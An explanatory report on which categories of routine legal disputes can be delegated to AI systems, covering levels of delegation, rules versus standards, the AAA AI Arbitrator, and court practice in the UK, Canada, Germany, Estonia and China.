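# Which routine disputes can be left to AI: criteria, limits and review

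## What does it mean to give a category of disputes to an AI system?

A dispute is a disagreement in which one side makes a claim and another resists it. They may disagree about a fact (did the parcel arrive?), a rule (does leaving it with a neighbour count as delivery?), or both. Disputes end when the sides settle, one of them gives up, or someone with authority decides. A decision may bind both sides, as a court judgment does, or it may be a recommendation that either side can reject.

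Alternative dispute resolution (ADR) means resolving disputes outside court, by negotiation, mediation, arbitration or an ombudsman. Online dispute resolution (ODR) means handling a dispute through an online process, whether or not a machine decides anything. The *Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution* (2016), issued by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), give non-binding guidance on ODR for low-value cross-border sales and service contracts. Wolters Kluwer's *The UNCITRAL Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution* describes the stages of the process: the parties negotiate through a platform, then a neutral third party such as a mediator helps them towards a settlement, and a final stage opens only if they still disagree. People can make all the decisions in this process.

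Delegation goes further and lets an automated system produce the outcome of a dispute, with or without a person's approval. Bounded delegation limits this to a dispute category, which is a class of disputes defined in advance by subject, value, parties and type of evidence. It also sets conditions for handing cases back to people and for ending the delegation altogether.

### A parcel, a parking ticket and a repair

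Suppose a buyer orders headphones for £40, nothing arrives, and the seller refuses a refund because the carrier's record shows a delivery. Delivery problems are very common in Britain. Post & Parcel's *Citizens Advice* reports that 37% of people had a problem with their most recent delivery, a figure from the survey described in the consumer charity's *Parcel problems reach record as 15 million people are let down*. The carrier's record can be false. One person told the charity that a driver threw a parcel over a back gate and then claimed to have handed it to the resident, but a video showed otherwise. An earlier survey, Citizens Advice's *Almost 15 million people experienced a problem with a parcel delivery*, found that 48% of those with a delivery problem had another when they tried to resolve it, such as getting no reply.

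The parking example concerns a penalty charge notice from a local council. Private car parks issue similar-looking notices, but those follow a separate route. The sums are small. Cumberland Council's *Pay for or challenge a Penalty Charge Notice* puts the charge at £50 or £70 by the time of a formal challenge. Appealing to the tribunal is free, and Central Bedfordshire Council's *Parking fines* lists the kinds of evidence drivers send in, such as photographs, pay-and-display tickets, maps, delivery notes and witness statements. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026), which covers Wales and England outside London, records 11,156 parking appeals received in the year.

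In the repair example, a tenant in social housing reports damp, the landlord is slow to act, and the tenant's complaint reaches the Housing Ombudsman. The Housing Ombudsman's *Annual Complaints Review 2024-25* records 7,082 determinations, 30% more than the year before, with 71% of complaints upheld. Some of the landlord's duties are precise. Awaab's Law, in force since October 2025, requires social landlords to complete emergency repairs within 24 hours and to fix dangerous damp and mould within set times, as Property118's *Social housing landlords fail to tackle repairs ahead of Awaab’s law* (2025) explains. Other questions, such as whether a landlord offered reasonable redress, call for judgment. Remedies also vary. Local Government Lawyer reports 26,901 interventions to put things right, nearly four for every determination, so a repair case often ends in more than a decision for or against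 the landlord.

### Where a dispute begins

An office that issues a fine or sets a benefit makes a first decision, and there is no dispute until someone contests it. For example, under the UK government's guidance, *Parking fines and penalty charge notices*, a driver who finds a council ticket on the windscreen has 28 days to challenge it informally. If the council rejects the challenge, it sends a "notice to owner", which opens another 28 days for a formal challenge. After a second rejection, the owner has 28 days to pay or appeal to an independent tribunal. The dispute begins with the first challenge, but the council judges its own ticket until the owner appeals to the tribunal.

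Vos (2026), the head of civil justice in England and Wales, makes the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, using a pension as an example. He argues that the government may use AI to decide how much a person gets, but that a final judicial decision is that person's last chance to challenge the amount. Experience with automated benefits or fines therefore only partly carries over to disputes, because no further appeal can correct a machine's mistake in the last one.

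The two kinds of decision can overlap in practice. Motorists won 3,519 parking appeals at the Traffic Penalty Tribunal in 2025–26, but councils did not contest 2,064 of them. Some appellants send in documents that the council never saw, such as proof that they had sold the car, and the council then cancels the penalty. In such cases the council corrects its own first decision, and no adjudicator has to choose between two accounts.

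Deciding a dispute also differs from mediating it. A mediator helps the parties find terms, and almost any lawful terms will do if both accept them. An adjudicator at the tribunal finds the facts and applies the law to them. The adjudicator cannot consider mitigating circumstances, though the council may offer to accept a reduced penalty. A reviewer can check an adjudicator's decision against the file and the law, but it is much harder to say that a settlement was wrong when both sides agreed to it. Accuracy is therefore easier to define for an AI system that decides than for one that mediates.

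### Levels of delegation

An AI system can take over more or less of the work. In rising order:

1. It sorts cases. The tribunal's software already does a little of this: if a motorist picks no type of hearing, the case goes automatically to an adjudicator for a decision on the papers.
2. It summarises the file. Mediators use AI assistants for this, according to Sullivan, Shack and Henry, in *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR*.
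3. It proposes a settlement, which either side may refuse. An older relative is automated negotiation, in which, as UNCITRAL describes it, each party offers a solution, usually a sum of money.
4. It drafts a decision for prior approval, meaning that a person checks and signs every draft before it takes effect. The American Arbitration Association's system for some construction disputes belongs here.
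5. It decides, subject to review on request. The outcome takes effect, and a person looks at it only if a party asks.
6. It decides finally, and no person looks at the case again.

Strictly speaking, delegation starts when the AI drafts a decision, since a summary or an offer is not an outcome. *AI systems in judicial decision making* uses a simpler scheme, in which AI either supports a human judge or acts as a "robot judge" that issues binding decisions. That scheme leaves out the move from prior approval to review on request, which may be the biggest step in delegation. A draft that needs prior approval has no effect until a person approves it, while a decision reviewed only on request stands unless a party asks for review. Many will not ask, because they are busy or do not know that they can.

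The name of a level can also obscure who is deciding. Software that "only sorts" claims is making decisions if it can reject them at intake. A judge who signs AI drafts may be doing less judging than the litigant supposes. In *AI and Civil Justice*, Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, asks whether a litigant who expects a human judge really gets one if the judge merely approves the AI's plan and reviews its draft.

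People seem to care which part of adjudication a machine does. Barysė and Sarel asked people how fair it would be to use algorithms at each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. Respondents generally rated acquiring information as the fairest use. These ratings are evidence about what people will accept, but they don't show whether a machine would select the right decision.

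### Rule-based automation and language models

Two different technologies can fill these roles. Rule-based automation applies fixed conditions that a person wrote, and gives the same output for the same input. For the missing headphones, it might refund the buyer if the carrier has logged no delivery within ten days (an illustrative limit), and otherwise refuse. A language model, which is an AI system trained on text, can read the buyer's account of what happened and write reasons for a decision.

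Rule-based systems fail by being rigid, a weakness Tang (2025) identifies in her study of automated courts, *Automated Decision-making*. If the driver falsely logs a delivery, the software refuses the refund because it has no condition for video evidence, and it will refuse every other buyer with a false log. But anyone who can read the conditions can find the fault, and one correction fixes it for everyone.

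A language model could take a description of the video into account, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Its answer may change with details that should make no difference. Sullivan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that suggests a salary of $79,375 for a lawyer with a name like Tamika and $82,485 when the name is changed to one like Todd. That test concerned job offers, but compensation for a neglected repair is also chosen from a range, and there is no obvious safeguard against the same fault. Models can also invent facts and legal authorities. Even senior judges disagree about how much this still matters, and neither of the two cited here offered a measurement. Vos said in April 2026 that events had largely disproved the fear that AI would never stop hallucinating. A month later, Briggs still expected fakes and mistakes in claims drafted by AI, at least for now.

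An inspector can check a rule-based system by reading its conditions line by line. A language model has no such conditions to read, so the inspector has to run it on many cases and count the errors.

### Why the choice is made by category

A court or marketplace that gives a category of disputes to an AI system decides once that the system will decide cases of that type. It can then test the system on past cases of the same type before using it, tell the parties in advance that the system will decide their case, and audit the results as a group. If it chose case by case, somebody would have to study each case before delegating it, which would take up much of the time that delegation was meant to save.

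General schemes for delegating work to AI take a similar approach. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, bases a system's autonomy on how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has performed "on this specific task type". A system that has never done a type of task is treated as unproven, whatever its general abilities, and gains autonomy only through evidence from its work at lower levels of autonomy. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of the work that AI agents could take over, rates individual tasks rather than whole occupations, because earlier estimates of automation risk fell considerably once researchers accounted for the variety of tasks within a job. Its ratings cover only technical feasibility, not what the law allows.

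Disputes also vary within a category. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal's figures for traffic appeals, for example, differ sharply by type. The charging authority did not contest 96% (450 of 467) of the successful appeals over unpaid tolls at the Dartford crossing. For parking, 59% of successful appeals were uncontested. A system might look excellent on the toll cases only because very few of them were really contested.

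A category therefore needs a scope statement, a written definition of which disputes the system may and may not decide. For example, a scope statement for parcel disputes might include buyers' non-delivery claims under £100 where the carrier has supplied a tracking record, and exclude any claim that alleges fraud.

### Where the boundary operates

The boundary of a category matters at three points in a case. At admission, a person or a program checks that the case fits the scope statement. At escalation, the system passes an admitted case to a person before a decision is issued, perhaps because the buyer has uploaded a video that contradicts the tracking record. At review, a party asks a person to look again after the decision. Escalation lowers coverage, which is the share of cases in the category that the system decides itself.

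The Traffic Penalty Tribunal has a human version of all three. Staff or adjudicators check each appeal at registration. In 2025–26 they declined to register 1,367 deficient appeals, giving reasons so that the motorists could correct them. Adjudicators then decide most cases on written submissions and exhibits, without hearing witnesses, but a motorist can ask to speak to the adjudicator, and the adjudicator can order someone to attend. Across all types of penalty that year, adjudicators made 13,232 decisions on the papers and held 3,297 hearings by telephone or video. Afterwards, a party can seek judicial review.

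### Claims that cost more than they are worth

Many small claims will get no decision at all unless a machine decides them. Hiring a lawyer to recover £40 would cost more than the claim is worth. In a 2016 review of the civil courts, Briggs named poor access to justice for small and moderate claims as the system's main weakness, and blamed the cost of lawyers and the risk of having to pay the other side's costs. The problem is worse for cross-border claims. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Online Dispute Resolution in International Electronic Operations* (2012) reported broad agreement that suing over a low-value purchase is generally unrealistic. ArbitralWomen adds that millions of disputes go without a remedy because most people have not heard of the ways to resolve them outside court.

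None of these sources includes a count of abandoned claims. Vos estimates that 15 million people in England and Wales have a civil dispute each year, including arguments over eBay purchases. Citizens Advice found that as many people had trouble with parcels in a single month. Either his estimate is low or most parcel trouble never becomes a claim.

Chatbots now draft passable claims in seconds for free, and Briggs expects a "tsunami" of small and moderate cases from people without lawyers. Court staff and judges take far longer just to read a claim, so he thinks the courts will have to use AI themselves to keep up. He guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle but would want a human where a home or access to children is at risk.

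Pressure of numbers is a poor guide to which disputes are suitable. Vos warns that courts with heavy caseloads may adopt machine decisions without asking whether they fit the type of case, and Sullivan and colleagues fear a two-tier system in which people with money get a human mediator and everyone else gets a cookie-cutter AI process. Six criteria bear on whether a category is suitable:

- the rule that the decider has to apply
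- the evidence that the decision rests on
- the stakes if the decision is wrong
- the system's measured accuracy
- a way back to a person
- legal permission

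## Which disputes do automated systems already decide?

Software already closes many disputes, but it seldom decides between two parties who are both still contesting the outcome. Online marketplaces handle the largest number of these disputes, and much of the work there involves applying fixed rules and helping the parties settle. Generative AI has gone further in private arbitration, although a person still signs the result. Courts mostly use software to prepare cases for a judge.

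### eBay's 60 million disputes

Writers on online dispute resolution often repeat that eBay resolves 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human involvement. These figures appear to come from Colin Rule, who ran dispute resolution at eBay and PayPal from 2003 to 2011, and seem to describe the site towards the end of that period. That would make them self-reported, about fifteen years old and older than today's language models.

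It also includes complaints from sellers, who used the same system when buyers had never paid. In either case the software asked fixed questions, suggested common solutions and carried messages between the two sides. Many disputes ended at that stage because the buyer paid, the seller gave a refund or somebody gave up. If the seller of the missing headphones refunds the £40 after an automatic message, the dispute ends without any work by eBay's staff or any decision by the software.

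The 90% is therefore best read as a measure of how rarely eBay's staff had to step in. It doesn't mean that a machine decided 54 million disputes a year, because it combines settlements, abandoned claims and outcomes imposed by fixed rules. It also comes without an error rate.

A marketplace also has advantages that a court would struggle to copy. It writes the terms that buyers and sellers accept when they join, it holds many of the records, and it can often move the money itself. It doesn't have to persuade the seller to take part once a dispute has begun.

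### Which cases the AI Arbitrator takes

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a non-profit body that administers private arbitrations, in which the parties agree to let an arbitrator decide instead of a court. In November 2025, it opened its AI Arbitrator to construction cases decided on documents alone. According to the launch statement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), a case must have only two parties, and both must opt in. The association said that this narrow start let it test the system's accuracy and oversight.

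The American Arbitration Association also started with construction because it already held a large stock of past decisions there. Its *MAICON 2025 Highlights* gives the advice "Start Where Data Is Strong". The association's developers, working with McKinsey's AI arm QuantumBlack, trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards (arbitrators' decisions) and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), also from the association.

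The formal rules are much looser than the launch statement. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) apply to any two-party dispute on the platform and mention neither construction nor a maximum value. The association can, however, remove any case that it thinks does not fit. Its *Release Notes* of July 2026 describe banners on the platform telling users that the service takes only monetary claims and offers no binding arbitration in California. A tenant therefore cannot currently use the service to make a landlord repair a damp wall.

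Reports of the value ceiling vary. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the cases only as "low value". Maclachlan's *Will AI create a K-shaped future for ADR?* (2026) mentions $100,000, but that figure comes from an executive at another dispute-resolution company, who is guessing which disputes parties might try the AI arbitrator on. If $25,000 is right, it looks like a working limit that the association could raise without amending its rules.

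### From the claim to the signed award

The rules, together with the product page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, and the account in the National Law Review, give the following sequence:

1. The claimant files a short account of the dispute, agrees to the rules and pays the fee. The respondent has ten business days to agree as well. If the respondent refuses, the association refunds the fee, and a contract that already calls for AAA arbitration sends the case down the ordinary route.
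2. The parties take turns to file arguments, exhibits and legal authorities, with ten business days for each turn. The system summarises what they file, and they can correct the summaries.
3. The system selects a human arbitrator from the association's roster. If a party objects on a ground such as bias, the association removes that arbitrator and the system appoints another.
4. The system writes a summary of the whole case, including a timeline and the main issues. The parties comment on it, and the arbitrator reads their comments.
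5. The arbitrator reviews the list of key issues. The system then analyses each one, and the arbitrator can give it feedback on the analysis.
6. The system drafts an award with brief reasons, which may include damages and costs. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it.

The parties never see the analysis in the fifth step or the draft in the sixth. A builder can correct a wrong delivery date in the summary, but cannot object if the system draws a bad conclusion from the right date. Only the arbitrator can catch that error. Once the award is out, the builder can ask the arbitrator to fix clerical, typographical and calculation errors, but not to reconsider the decision.

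This is prior approval. Under the rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, while according to the product page the tool "does not make case decisions on its own". The two descriptions are compatible, but they give rather different impressions of who decides.

The American Arbitration Association seems to have noticed the difficulty. The first version of its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) described the arbitrator's job as "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the AI's decision, and the amended version of February 2026 adds "revising as needed". The amended version also tightens the opt-in: the timetable for submissions can start only once the respondent has agreed, whereas before it could start once the respondent's deadline had passed.

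Neither version sets out how much of the file the arbitrator must read. A lawyer writing on Mondaq complains that the association has published no firm guidance on how deep this review must go, and wonders what will happen to the review once large numbers of cases make the work routine.

The software forces some engagement by requiring arbitrators to give feedback on the key issues before they move on to the amounts. Until the July 2026 release, however, a fault let them skip ahead without finishing. Since that release, the case highlights page may still wrongly indicate that the claimant filed no position statement, and the case summary may still fail to appear. The American Arbitration Association invites users who encounter these faults to contact it so that it can confirm that the arbitrator has everything relevant. These are software bugs rather than errors of legal reasoning, but an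 arbitrator who relies on the summary screens could start with a false picture of the case.

### Fees, claimed savings and one case

Filing a claim or counterclaim costs $2,500, which covers administration and the human arbitrator's pay. The fee is a tenth of a $25,000 claim and half of a $5,000 claim. The service is no use for the smallest claims, such as one for the price of a pair of headphones, because the fee exceeds the amount in dispute.

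The American Arbitration Association is the source of all the savings estimates for its AI arbitrator, and they don't quite agree. Before the launch, its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* cited early testing in which cases finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. The product page now advertises cost savings of 35–45%. Akin Gump reports a projection that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would cut the time by 50% at the low end of the ranges and 40% at the high end, about double the 20–25% cited from early testing.

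The shorter projection is also hard to reconcile with the timetable in the rules. If both sides use all their time, the respondent's answer and three rounds of submissions take 40 business days, or eight weeks, before the parties comment on the case summary and the arbitrator finishes the award. An award in 30 to 45 days is possible only if the parties file early or the association starts counting later. Automated drafting does little to shorten the time parties take to gather documents such as invoices.

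Hardly anyone has used the system, at least on the figures available for early 2026. Bridget McCormack, the association's chief executive, said in February that AI arbitration "has officially one case on its docket", as Maclachlan reports. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) adds that the system had not issued its first award as of March. The savings published before then must therefore come from tests or projections, and there were no awards to check for accuracy.

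Quinn Emanuel partly attributes the empty docket to the need for both sides to consent. They can do so in advance, but the National Law Review points out that an existing contract naming the association's rules does not opt them in, so businesses would have to write new clauses. Otherwise both sides have to agree after the dispute starts, when the side that owes money may see little benefit in a quicker decision. The lawyer on Mondaq, who has done mostly intellectual property work for over twenty years, could not recall a single dispute that both parties had wanted to arbitrate. That is one person's experience in a different field, but it makes the empty docket less surprising. eBay never faced this problem because its users accepted the process when they accepted its terms.

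### Plans for more types of case

In September 2025 the association promised to add other industries, other types of dispute and higher-value claims during 2026. According to the National Law Review, insurance disputes between service providers and those who pay them would come next, because there are many of them and the sums are low. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association expects to expand into consumer and employment law eventually. That would be a bigger change, because a worker or shopper often faces a company that wrote the arbitration clause.

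There is little sign that the extension has happened. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), written in September, still describes the AI Arbitrator as a product for documents-only construction disputes.

A companion product, the Resolution Simulator, has developed faster. The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced it in March for use by one party to a construction dispute. That party uploads its own material and receives a simulated decision, which it can use to plan its arguments or decide whether to accept an offer. The law firm Dechert said the version due in June would also cover commercial disputes.

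The simulator doesn't need the other side's consent, which probably makes it easier to sell. Using it isn't delegation, though, because it leaves the dispute unresolved. It also works from one party's account, so if a subcontractor leaves out the emails in which the main contractor complained about the work, the simulated decision won't reflect them. Heavy use would be evidence that lawyers find the predictions useful, but not that the AI Arbitrator decides contested cases correctly.

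### A Canadian competitor

In August 2026 a Toronto company, ADR Chambers (2026), launched a similar service called aiADR. It also relies on prior approval. The AI finds the facts, applies the law and reaches a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews the award before the company releases it. The parties pay a fixed fee, and the company says the process takes less than two months. Its launch statement contains no caseload, test results or upper limit on the value of disputes.

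The AAA chose one industry and trained its system on awards from that industry. aiADR is for "small dollar value disputes" on any subject, and the company says it familiarised the system with Canadian case law in general. A low value limits the harm a mistake can do, but it doesn't make the disputes similar. An unpaid invoice and a badly laid floor may involve the same amount of money but need quite different evidence, so good results on invoice disputes would be weak evidence that the system can handle flooring disputes.

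The human arbitrator's role also sounds narrower in Canada. The AAA's arbitrator can rewrite any part of the draft and has to sign the award. ADR Chambers says its arbitrator reviews the award to confirm that "the reasoning is sound". A reviewer who checked only the reasoning would miss a mistake such as a misread exhibit. ADR Chambers may well expect more of its arbitrators than one sentence in a press release conveys. It has some reason to, since a decision in Canada has already set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*.

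### Courts and tribunals

Public bodies mostly do not use robot judges, despite their reputation for doing so. At British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, for example, the process is online but people decide the cases. The tribunal handles small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, among other disputes. A program called the Solution Explorer first asks people fixed questions and gives them legal information and template letters. If they go on to file a claim, they can negotiate, and tribunal staff may help them reach an agreement. If that fails, a tribunal member decides the case, usually on written submissions. The software may well prevent some disputes from going further, but it cannot decide who wins.

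Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that it was looking at automating steps in the courts' payment-order procedure, in which a creditor applies for an order that a debtor pay a sum of money. If the debtor objects, the fast procedure ends and the claim can go on to an ordinary court. A 2019 *WIRED* report that Estonia was planning an AI judge for small claims was largely a misunderstanding, and the ministry denied in 2022 that any such project existed.

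The procedure is meant for debts that nobody contests. This makes it a good candidate for fixed rules but a weak precedent for deciding disputes, since a case leaves the procedure as soon as the debtor contests the debt. The risk is to debtors who have a good defence but don't reply, because a program would treat their silence the same way as that of people who owe the money.

German courts have used software to help with large numbers of nearly identical claims, many of them from airline passengers. The local court in Frankfurt, which serves the country's busiest airport, tried a tool called Frauke on claims for delayed flights. EU law at the time set compensation at €250, €400 or €600, depending mainly on the distance. Frauke extracted details such as the flight number and the length of the delay from the parties' documents and helped the judge assemble a judgment from standard passages.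 The judge still decided the case, which mattered most when the airline blamed extraordinary circumstances such as bad weather, because the distance and the length of the delay do not show whether that excuse is valid.

China's courts have gone further in building AI into everyday work. In 2024 a court in Shenzhen introduced a system based on a language model, which helps judges with drafting, among other uses. But under national policy, set out in a Supreme People's Court opinion of December 2022, AI may assist judges but must not decide in their place. The policy alone doesn't show how far busy judges depart from a draft in practice.

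### What the chosen disputes have in common

Most of these systems handle claims for money between two sides. The sums are usually small, and most of the evidence is already in writing. The same few questions tend to recur, such as whether the buyer paid, how late the plane was, or whether the debtor objected.

Construction fits this pattern less well than the others, because whether a contractor's work was good enough can be a matter of judgment on which competent arbitrators might disagree. The American Arbitration Association tries to keep the hardest cases out. When asked whether its system was suitable for complex or subjective cases, it answered "Not yet". But it chose construction partly because it had past awards to train the system on, and a large archive of awards doesn't make new disputes easy to decide. An institution's choice of category is therefore weak evidence that the category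 is suitable, since the choice may reflect the available data, the size of the backlog or the ease of getting consent.

None of these arbitration services or courts lets a language model issue a binding decision without a person's approval. Marketplaces could be doing so for small refunds, since they can change their software without telling anyone, but eBay's old figure is not evidence that they are. Anyone who wants to let a language model decide alone will have to rely mainly on tests, because these deployments provide no record of real disputes decided that way.

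## What kind of rule can a machine apply reliably?

A machine is easiest to trust with a dispute when a provision sets in advance which result follows from which facts. Lawyers call such a provision a rule. A standard, such as a duty to act "reasonably", leaves the decision-maker to work out what the law requires in each case. The tenant's complaint involves both a rule, the 24-hour deadline for emergency repairs, and a standard, "reasonable redress".

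### Rules, standards and the cases in between

The legal economist Kaplow (1992) explained in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules and standards differ partly in timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at "excessive speed" is a standard. In both cases a court may have to find out how fast the car was going, but under the standard it also has to decide how fast was too fast.

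A rule such as a speed limit takes more work to write than a standard, because somebody has to study the roads and choose the number, but it takes less work to apply each time. Rules therefore save work overall when the same situation comes up often. Institutions also most want to automate disputes of this kind.

In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates a law's complexity, meaning how finely it distinguishes between kinds of behaviour, from the question of when lawmakers or judges supply the detail. A tax schedule with hundreds of conditions is hard work for a person but easy for a program, while "Drive carefully" is very hard to program despite being only two words long. A scope statement that admits only "simple" disputes could therefore select the wrong ones, since a short provision may leave nearly all of the thinking to the decider.

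A rule can also give the wrong result even when it is applied correctly. The 55 mph limit penalizes a safe driver who exceeds it on an empty road but not a dangerous one doing 50 in fog, and a machine that applied the limit perfectly would do the same.

Even a clear rule leaves some cases unsettled. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a bicycle or roller skates. General words have clear cases and borderline ones, and the decider must make a choice in the borderline ones. Better drafting can reduce their number but can't eliminate them, because nobody foresees every case.

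When a case falls in the core of a rule, a reviewer who knows the facts can check the machine's answer by working out the right one. Under a standard, or at the fringe of a rule, two competent reviewers may disagree, so an answer that differs from one reviewer's doesn't show that the machine was wrong.

### Compensation for a delayed flight

Flight delays make a good test, because EU law combines a rule and a standard in a single claim. The amounts come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2004), and a reform has just left them alone. According to Mondaq's *Evolution Delivered* (2026), the amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 2 October 2026 and enters into force on 22 October, but most of it will not apply until 23 October 2027. For now, airlines and courts still work from the 2004 text:

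| Flight | Compensation |
|---|---|
| 1,500 km or less | €250 |
| More than 1,500 km, within the EU | €400 |
| Between 1,500 and 3,500 km, other flights | €400 |
| All other flights | €600 |

Anyone who programmed the 2004 text alone would make a serious mistake. Its article on delay gives passengers meals, hotel rooms and, after five hours, a refund, but no compensation. The Court of Justice of the EU extended compensation to passengers who arrive three hours or more late, in a 2009 judgment known as *Sturgeon*. With that judgment included, the entitlement looks like this:

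1. Did the flight leave from an EU airport, or fly into the EU with an EU airline? If neither, refuse the claim.
2. Did the passenger reach the final destination at least three hours late? If not, refuse.
3. Measure the distance by the great-circle method, which gives the shortest route over the earth's surface. If it is 1,500 km or less, the amount is €250.
4. If the distance is greater, the amount is €400 for a flight within the EU or one of up to 3,500 km, and €600 for the rest.
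5. If the amount is €600 and the delay was under four hours, the airline may pay half.
6. Can the airline prove that extraordinary circumstances caused the delay, and that it could not have avoided the delay even by taking all reasonable measures? If so, refuse. If not, order payment.

For a passenger who flies from Frankfurt to Athens, about 1,800 km, and lands three hours and twenty minutes late, the first five steps give €400. Any two people with a map and a clock will get the same figure, and a short program can compute it.

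The program still has to contain the right rule. A guide for passengers on the Hungarian government's website kormanyhivatalok.hu (2025) lists compensation of €400 for flights between 1,500 and 3,500 km and €600 for "all other flights", with no exception for long flights inside the EU. Helsinki to Gran Canaria is well over 3,500 km, and both airports are in the EU. A program based on the guide would award every passenger on that flight €600 instead of the €400 set by the regulation.

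### "Extraordinary circumstances"

The sixth step is different because the 2004 regulation doesn't define extraordinary circumstances, though its preamble gives examples such as bad weather, security risks and strikes. According to Mondaq's *EU Overhauls Air Passenger Rights*, this has led to considerable uncertainty and extensive interpretation by the courts.

The reform is meant to turn some of this case law into rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Joint text approved by the Conciliation Committee* (2026), which negotiators settled in June, requires an event to be both outside the airline's normal activity and beyond its actual control. An annex lists events that qualify, such as natural disasters, hidden manufacturing defects and damage by animals.

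Even a list may be hard for a machine to apply, because several of its entries contain standards of their own. Bad weather counts only if it is "incompatible with the safe operation of the flight". A strike by the airline's own staff counts only if it arises from demands that only public authorities can satisfy, so a walkout over pay would not count, but one over state pensions might. It is unclear whether a strike over both would count. The list is also open-ended, so somebody must assess any unlisted event case by case.

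Even if the event is on the list, the airline must still prove that it directly caused the delay and that reasonable measures would not have prevented the delay. Suppose a storm closed Frankfurt airport for an hour in the morning and the Athens flight left four hours late that evening. A program can confirm the storm from weather records. But whether the airline should have had a spare aircraft or left more time between flights depends on what can reasonably be expected of an airline, which the regulation does not quantify.

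A recent German case depended on what had caused a flight delay. Two passengers claimed compensation from European Air Charter because their flight from Düsseldorf to Varna was more than three hours late. As Agence Europe's *Air passenger compensation* reports, the EU's General Court held in March 2026 that an airline cannot rely on an extraordinary circumstance affecting an earlier flight if its own independent decision delayed the later one. The airline had chosen to wait for passengers. A program that searched the file for an extraordinary event earlier in the day could have found one and refused the claim.

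### Delegating part of a category

A system could therefore carry out the first five steps of a flight compensation claim and order payment whenever the airline raises no defence. If the airline pleads extraordinary circumstances, a person would carry out the sixth step. This division is legally sound because the airline bears the burden of proof and loses if it offers nothing.

The reform should make it easier to divide the work between software and people. Under the joint text, an airline has 30 days to pay or justify its refusal, and it must identify the listed event or explain why an unlisted one qualifies. Software can check that an explanation arrived on time and named an event, but a person still has to judge whether the explanation is sound.

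The obvious weakness is that the airline decides whether to plead the defence, and so how many cases the machine can close. If the human route is slower, an airline that wants to delay paying has a reason to plead a storm in every case. The machine would then close fewer cases, and the institution would come under pressure to let it assess the defence as well. The claims left to the machine might be mostly uncontested, like the successful toll appeals from the Dartford crossing, though getting those passengers paid without a hearing would still be useful.

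The other examples divide in a similar way. Software can compare a parcel's logged delivery date with the deadline, but deciding whether a porch was a safe place to leave the headphones takes judgment. In the parking appeal, a rule can usually settle whether a ticket had expired, but it is up to the council whether to be lenient with a driver who had an emergency. For the damp flat, a program can count the hours between report and repair once somebody has decided that the problem was an emergency.

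German administrative law has a related test. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the facts are known, such as whether to order the demolition of an unlawful building. A margin of judgment covers assessments that the courts review only in part, such as exam marks. The Act also requires officials who use automated systems to consider any relevant facts the person concerned provides that the automated process would miss.

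Section 35a comes close to the distinction between rules and standards but doesn't match it. German law contains many vague terms that give officials neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. For example, an authority can ban an "unreliable" trader from business, and the courts will decide for themselves whether the trader was unreliable. In law that question has one correct answer, so the wording of section 35a does not exclude it from automation, even though answering it in practice takes plenty of judgment. "Extraordinary circumstances" would raise the same problem. An institution that borrowed the German test would also need to ask whether reviewers who have the same file can agree on the answer.

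Section 35a also applies only to decisions by public authorities, not to court judgments. It is a precedent for using the type of legal question to decide what can be automated, but not for letting a machine make the final decision in a dispute.

### Damages for personal injury

Some senior lawyers would use AI for much more than fixed sums. In *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (2025) said that nobody could really tell him why AI should not assess personal injury damages from the cases in the textbooks. He estimated that an AI would take a couple of minutes, while the wait for a judge might be two years. By April 2026 he was citing in support a report on AI and civil justice by the French legal think tank Le Club des Juristes. According to Vos, the report identifies the assessment as "very much a mechanical or algorithmic exercise" once a machine has every relevant recent judgment. The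 recommendation he quotes is more cautious, and is only that such systems "be considered" for compensation claims.

Much of the work of assessing injury damages follows published figures. Judges in England and Wales consult guidelines that give a range of awards for each type of injury. For lost earnings, they commonly multiply the claimant's yearly loss by a figure from actuarial tables, which allow for factors such as life expectancy and the return on investing a lump sum. For example, a loss of £20,000 a year and a multiplier of 15 would give an award of £300,000.

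Multiplying £20,000 by 15 doesn't require a judge, but the parties argue about the £20,000. If the claimant could go back to work part-time and lose only £10,000 a year, the award falls to £150,000. To choose between those figures, the judge may have to decide questions the tables don't cover: whether the accident caused the back pain or merely aggravated an old problem, which of two doctors is right about recovery, and whether the claimant would have won a promotion.

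Pain and the loss of ordinary pleasures are harder still. Two people may have the same wrist fracture, but one is a keen violinist. A guideline range leaves room for that difference but does not set its value. A machine could reproduce the usual figure for a broken wrist and still fail to account for how the injury affected the violinist.

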